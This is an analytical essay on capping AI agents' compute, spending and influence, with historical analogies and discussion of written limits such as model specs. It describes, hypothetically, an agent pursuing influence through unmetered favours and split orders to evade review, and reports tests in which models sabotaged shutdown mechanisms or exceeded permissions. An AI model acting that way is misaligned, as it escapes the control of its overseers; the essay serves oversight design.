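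A cap might also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas at larger scales. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once a cap stopped training runs from growing. However, the experiments only went up to 10^18 operations, and developers can improve their training data without larger runs.

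The opposite could happen if AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could find still better algorithms. Tadepalli modelled this, holding compute and the number of human researchers fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, each with different assumptions. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, and that the result depends mainly on how fast efficiency grows. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

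Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it may understate how much a cap would slow research. In a rough calculation of the same feedback, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The recent figure is about 9 per cent, though it appears to be rising.

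### Using more compute after training

A developer can also use more compute when a model answers a question, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds for training compute don't count this extra compute. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by using more compute on each question.

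Whether this reduces total computation depends on how many questions the model has to answer. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters and needs 100,000 extra tokens of reasoning per question. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10^16 extra operations per question. The developer saved 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training, so the extra reasoning would cancel that out only after about 5 billion questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number in weeks. A criminal group that needs answers to a thousand questions would avoid nearly all the computation needed to train the larger model.

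If dangerous uses need a great deal of reasoning, they may be possible only on large clusters. Barnett points out that an overseer would already be monitoring those clusters. A limit on training runs would then also need rules about inference in the same buildings.

For a single agent, the natural cap is on inference compute, so longer reasoning counts towards it. Efficiency gains still weaken this cap. The main estimate in Tadepalli's paper is that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. If that continued for three years, an agent capped at 100 chip-hours a week could do work that takes about 3,300 chip-hours today.

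### The dispute over fixed thresholds

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that fixed thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models often overtake larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it on common tests, with 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and only about 7 × 10^23 operations. A limit of 10^24 operations would have allowed Llama 3 8B while forbidding Falcon 180B.

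Hooker did not want regulators to ignore compute altogether. Hooker recommended that regulators who use thresholds adjust them as the technology changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate takes little effort, and a high threshold spares small developers. Regulators can then examine the models above the threshold and decide what further duties to impose based on what those models can do. Heim and Koessler thought compute alone should not determine those duties.

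The two positions differ less than they seem to, and Hooker's objection weakens the case for a prohibition more than the case for a filter. Either kind of rule can miss a dangerous model that needed little compute. But a regulator can set a filter's threshold low to catch more of these models, because a harmless model above it only has to go through some tests, whereas a prohibition at the same level would forbid that model.

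Even a threshold used as a filter needs a clear purpose, because some purposes require raising it over time and others require lowering it. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers would have to rise at the same rate, from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. Legal researchers cited by Ansari have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular ability would have to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, it would fall from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, less than a two-hundredth of the first threshold.

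### Missile launchers, fishing boats and campaign donations

Governments have had these problems with much older caps. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which included a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. Each side could use satellites to count the launchers, which were silos in the ground and tubes on submarines. The agreement didn't cap warheads because they were inside the missiles, where satellites could not detect them.

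The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes, enough to attack 1,710 targets with one warhead per missile. But both countries were learning to fit several separately aimed warheads on one missile. By 1978, 550 American land-based missiles carried three each and 496 submarine missiles carried about ten each, so the same 1,710 launchers could attack about 7,300 different targets.

Better algorithms let an agent do more under a cap on compute, just as putting more warheads on each missile let a country add warheads under the 1972 freeze on launchers. A missile could lift only so much, so the freeze did imply a ceiling on warheads, but that ceiling was several times higher than the number in service in 1972. The START I treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, and it relied on inspectors to check what satellites could not observe.

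Limits on fishing effort have weakened more slowly. When a government restricts the number of boats or their days at sea, owners can still buy stronger engines, better nets and sonar. In 1969 the Canadian government limited the number of salmon boats in British Columbia, and owners began replacing small boats with large ones. The authorities then limited tonnage, and later length as well.

The biologists Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates in 2019 and found that a vessel's catching power typically grows by 2 to 4 per cent a year. After ten years of growth at 3 per cent, a fleet limited to 1,000 boat-days can catch as much as it once could in 1,344. Catching power would take 37 years to triple at that rate, whereas AI training efficiency triples every year by even the lowest common estimate. An overseer of AI might therefore not have the time that a fisheries ministry has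 to notice the growth and tighten the limit.

Many fisheries now limit the catch itself. In Alaska's halibut fishery, regulators kept shortening the season as more boats joined, and by the early 1990s it lasted two or three days a year in the main areas. In 1995 they gave each owner a share of the total catch, and the season lengthened to about eight months. This works because anyone can weigh fish at the dock and add up the tonnes. Dangerous AI abilities have no such unit, so an overseer cannot easily switch to limiting them directly.

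American campaign finance law uses an excellent unit, the dollar, but donors found a way around the limits on donations to candidates. Congress limited donations to federal candidates in 1974, and by 2024 the limit was $3,300 per election. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations but struck down limits on what people spend independently of a candidate. Court rulings in 2010 allowed independent groups to raise unlimited sums.

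OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted about $340 million of outside spending in the 2008 election cycle and about $4.5 billion in 2024. Elon Musk gave more than $250 million to outside groups in 2024, almost 40,000 times the $6,600 he could legally give a candidate across the primary and general elections.

A more accurate meter would not have kept the missile, fishing or campaign finance caps from weakening. People got more out of each metered unit under the missile and fishing caps, while campaign donors switched to a close substitute that the Constitution, as the Court reads it, prevents Congress from capping.

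### Raising costs and buying time

A cap can be worthwhile even if it sets no upper limit on outcomes, partly because substitutes usually cost more. Independent groups generally pay higher prices than candidates for television advertising, and they cannot legally coordinate it with the campaign. A donor who helps a candidate through such a group therefore gets less for each dollar.

In the earlier example, suppose each unit of M and U costs the same and ρ is 0.5. Without a cap, the cheapest way for an agent to reach an output of 1,000 would be to use 1,000 units of each resource. With M capped at 100, it would need about 2,835 units of U, which raises the total cost by 47 per cent. At ρ = −1 with the same cap, costs rise steeply as output nears the ceiling of 200. An output of 190 would take 1,900 units of U and cost more than five times as much as without the cap.

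A cap can also delay an outcome. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as the cap allows. If efficiency improves g times a year, the developer has to wait

log 10 ÷ log g

years until a legal run can match the one it wanted. That is about two years at 3 times a year, one year at 10 times and seven months at 60 times. The delay may be longer if the cap slows research, or shorter if developers who cannot buy more compute put more effort into efficiency. SALT I bought time of this kind, since its freeze on launchers held while the two countries negotiated about warheads.

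For a single agent, a delay gives the developer more chances to notice a problem. Suppose an agent starts an unauthorised project that needs 1,000 chip-hours. It could finish in an hour with unrestricted use of 1,000 chips, but would need at least ten weeks under a cap of 100 chip-hours a week. If the developer reviews the agent's logs every week and each review has an independent 30 per cent chance of revealing the project, the chance of catching it within ten weeks is about 97 per cent. The agent could shorten those ten weeks by renting chips elsewhere or having somebody else do part of the work.

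## Caps on resources that have no good meter

An agent that has reached its cap on compute or spending can still gain from resources that nobody meters, so an overseer may want to limit those too. Influence is the hardest to limit because it has no unit. Suppose an agent runs purchasing for a bicycle maker, choosing among 40 suppliers and spending $20 million a year with them. A supplier that depends on these orders has a reason to please the agent. If asked, it might give the agent free use of its computers, or tell the bicycle maker's managers that replacing the agent would disrupt deliveries.

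The company wants cheap parts on time, and it wants the agent to have no more hold over suppliers than that requires. Four kinds of limit are available:

| Kind of limit | Rule for the purchasing agent | What the limit supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a proxy | Orders may make up at most 20 per cent of any supplier's sales | A unit |
| Limit at a conversion point | The accounts department must release every payment | A sensor and a gate, for influence that costs money |
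| List of permitted actions | The agent may request quotes and order from approved suppliers, and nothing else | A gate that needs no unit |
| Written limit | Training and instructions forbid the agent to build up influence the job doesn't require | Coverage of every kind of influence, if the agent complies |

### Capping something that stands in for influence

The company cannot count influence, but it can calculate its share of a supplier's sales if the supplier discloses its total. Listed American companies already have to report when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of their revenue.

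Such a cap costs money when the best supplier reaches the limit. Suppose the company needs 10,000 frames a year, the cheapest supplier charges $100 each and the next cheapest charges $110. If the cap allows only 6,000 frames from the cheapest, the company pays an extra $40,000.

The proxy may also stop tracking influence once the company caps it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when authorities try to use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

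In the 1970s, for example, the Bank of England capped the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits by penalising banks that exceeded a set limit, a scheme that bankers called the corset. The banks responded by helping their customers lend to one another directly, which kept the loans off the banks' books. The official measure of the money supply was lower as a result, but companies went on borrowing. After the scheme ended in June 1980, the lending returned to the banks and the measure rose by about 5 per cent in a month.

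Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why people neglect what their employer does not measure. In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, t₁, and one it cannot, t₂. The worker's pay is

pay = s + α × t₁

where s is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured effort. If both tasks are equally tiring, any bonus above zero leads the worker to put all the effort into t₁. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to favour either task, and may be willing to divide a normal day's effort as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, a flat salary is therefore better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure t₁ perfectly. A school that pays teachers only for test results takes this risk with everything the tests leave out.

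A bonus draws effort towards the measured task, whereas a cap pushes it away. Suppose the purchasing agent wants influence over a supplier and has 10 units of effort. It can put m units into larger orders, which the company measures, and u units into favours that nobody records, such as early news of the company's plans. Its influence is

√m + √u

Without a cap, the agent does best by putting 5 units into each, which gives it an influence of 4.47. If a cap holds m to 1, the agent puts the other 9 into favours and its influence is 4. The cap cuts the metered amount by 80 per cent but influence by only 11 per cent.

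This shift happens only if the agent wants influence. An agent that cares only about price might make a supplier dependent by accident, but it would have no reason to replace the lost orders with favours. A proxy is therefore much better at limiting influence that arises as a by-product than influence that the agent seeks. Even then, the same figure can reflect different degrees of dependence. A supplier with a waiting list of other customers can lose 20 per cent of its sales without much harm, while a struggling one might close if it lost 10 per cent.

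### Limits where money turns into something else

An overseer can also place the limit at a conversion point, a transaction that turns one resource into another. Examples are an agent's payment to a cloud company for rented chips and the wages it pays to people it hires. The overseer does not need to measure what the agent gains, as long as it can see and refuse the transaction.

The bicycle maker's accounts department can refuse to pay any invoice that does not match an order and a delivery record. Many companies already make this check to prevent fraud. The check works whatever the agent's goal, provided the agent cannot alter the records or approve its own payments.

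Tax collection is good evidence that conversion points work. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers fail to report about 1 per cent of wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from. It estimates that they fail to report about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports or withholds tax from. People who intend to underreport may prefer the second kind of income, but that probably explains only part of such a large gap.

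The main drawback is time. If the agent places 200 orders a week and a person spends five minutes on each, the checks take about 17 hours a week. The company could review only orders above $10,000, but the agent could then replace one order of $49,500 with five of $9,900. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. The accounts department can deal with splitting more simply by adding up each supplier's orders over a month.

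A conversion point does nothing about influence that costs no money. For example, the agent could promise future orders, reveal a rival's bid or overlook a late delivery. To catch some of this, the company could ask suppliers to tell a manager whenever the agent requests anything outside an order. But the suppliers that depend most on the agent would be the least likely to report it.

### A list of permitted actions

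The company can close off many of these free channels by listing what the agent may do. For example, the agent could request quotes on a standard form, compare them, and order from approved suppliers at the quoted price. Software would block everything else, including free-text messages and changes to payment terms. Each action is either on the list or not, so the company doesn't need to measure influence.

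Computer security has long followed a similar rule, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program should have only the permissions its job requires. Holmström and Milgrom similarly concluded that the harder it is to measure performance in a worker's main job, the more the employer should restrict what else the worker may do, because it can't rely on bonuses to keep the worker focused on that job.

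A permission list makes the agent less useful and less adaptable. If free negotiation would have saved 4 per cent on annual purchases of $20 million, the standard form costs the company $800,000 a year. If a supplier's factory floods, the agent has no permitted way to ask what the supplier can still deliver.

Permitted actions can also add up to something the company did not intend. If the agent gives every monthly frame order to the lowest bidder, and each order is on the list of permitted actions, the losing bidders may have stopped making frames after two years, and the winner may depend on the agent for most of its sales. Osogami's proposal to limit how long an agent can act without human intervention addresses this problem, but a monthly human review might still find nothing wrong with any single order.

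Lists are harder to check if the agent can change anyone's permissions, for example by adding suppliers to the approved list or delegating to other agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible set of rules, whether a user could eventually gain a particular permission. Such a procedure does exist for some simpler systems. This is a good reason to keep a list short and to let only people change it.

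### Writing the limit into the agent's instructions

A written rule can cover favours, promises and anything else the other limits miss. Developers already train their models on documents that contain such rules.

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) forbade its models to pursue goals of their own, including "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". A model could consider resources only as a means of carrying out its instructions. For longer tasks, the document required "a clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy", which sets out:

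- the sub-goals the model may pursue
- the side effects it may cause, such as the time or money it spends and the data or access it needs
- the points at which it must stop and ask for approval.

Every scope also had to include a time limit, after which the model would stop until somebody confirmed a new scope. The document prohibited "resource acquisition" unless the instructions explicitly authorised it. Any agents the model delegated work to had to keep to the same scope.

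OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form that software could check. For the purchasing agent, the record might list two permitted tools, a maximum cost of $400,000 a week and a finishing time of Friday evening. A platform could enforce all of these from outside the agent. The record had no field for influence, so a rule against building influence over suppliers would have to go under additional details, where only the agent could apply it.

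OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). One addition prohibits the model from getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which would cover a purchasing agent that asked one supplier to put pressure on another. However, OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to a lower one, so users can explicitly override it.

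Anthropic relies more on the model's character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". They give the highest priority to the model being "broadly safe", which means "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee the dispositions and actions of AI". This includes not seeking or keeping power in unauthorised ways. The limit needs no unit because it depends on whether the power is authorised, not on how much the model has.

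A written limit is easy to state, but the agent has to interpret it. Suppose a supplier offers a 5 per cent discount in return for a two-year exclusive contract. Accepting would save the company money and also make the supplier more dependent on the agent. An agent trying to follow the limit could reasonably accept or refuse. It could ask a manager, but first it would have to notice that the offer raised a question of influence.

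### What happens to the appeal of a cap

A cap was attractive because it would hold whatever the agent's goals turned out to be. A written limit holds only if training has made the agent willing to follow it and able to recognise when it applies. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training could leave a version of Claude with harmful values or mistaken views. Limits are most needed for an agent with harmful values, which is also the agent most likely to ignore a written one.

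Training a model to follow a narrow rule may still be easier than giving it good goals in general. Askell and colleagues note that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and a violation can show the developer that something is wrong. This helps much more with a rule such as "order only from approved suppliers" than with a rule about influence, where a reviewer would have to make the same difficult judgement as the agent.

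OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. They wrote the constitution for general-access models and say that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

In tests, AI models have seriously violated explicit instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that several leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. They did so even when they were told not to interfere with it, in some cases up to 97 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 also did more than it was permitted to when it used fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

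Both sets of tests put unusual pressure on the models, so the results are a poor guide to how models behave in everyday work. But they show that a written prohibition can fail even when its meaning is fairly clear. They provide little evidence about slow accumulation, such as an agent becoming important to its suppliers over two years. That kind of accumulation would be harder to test and easier for the agent to justify.

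Supporters of written limits can reply that developers don't have to rely on them alone. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one part of a broader safety strategy, and Anthropic wants Claude to support human oversight partly because training may have failed. Trained restraint and external limits also tend to fail in different cases. The accounts department can stop a purchasing agent with bad intentions if it needs money to act on them, and training may restrain a well-intentioned agent that could gain influence without spending money. The remaining danger is an agent with bad intentions that needs nothing the company meters.

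How much protection the two kinds of limit provide together depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that training has left the agent wanting influence, and external limits miss 40 per cent of the ways to get it. If the agent chose a way at random, there would be a 2 per cent chance that it wanted influence and got past the limits. If it understood the limits, it would choose a way they miss, and the chance would be close to 5 per cent. External limits would then help mainly by forcing the agent to use slower or less effective methods.

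### Would a cap on agency provide a meter?

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, the 2025 paper that proposed a legal maximum for agency, also proposes a way to measure it. It divides agency into three dimensions: how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. It would measure them with representation engineering, a technique that works on the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

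To measure persistence, for example, researchers could record these numbers while the model processes stories about people who persevere and stories about people who give up. The average difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction inside the model. The model's persistence score is how far its internal state lies along that direction, and researchers can make the model less persistent by pushing the state back along it.

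Unlike a written limit, this could let the developer score a model's agency without relying on what the model claims about itself, and lower that score without the model's agreement. But the score would be a proxy, and training a model to score well might change the score more than the behaviour. Different models also represent ideas differently, so a score of 0.6 on two models need not indicate the same level of agency. Regulators would have to calibrate each model's score against its behaviour and decide how much weight to give each dimension. Even then, agency scores, like test scores, could not be meaningfully added together, so they might support a ceiling for each system but not a cap on the total. Measuring them would also require access to the model's internals.

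Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang take a simpler approach in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define a five-level ordinal scale by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A cap at the fourth level would require a person to approve certain actions, so it would amount to a permission rule. It would also share a weakness of such rules that OpenAI warns about in the Model Spec, which is that too many trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically. A manager with 200 orders a week to approve might well do so.

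For the bicycle maker, neither measure would directly limit influence. A purchasing agent that gave up its goals easily and needed a manager's approval for each order would count as having little agency, but a supplier that got 60 per cent of its sales through the agent's recommendations would have good reason to do what the agent asked.
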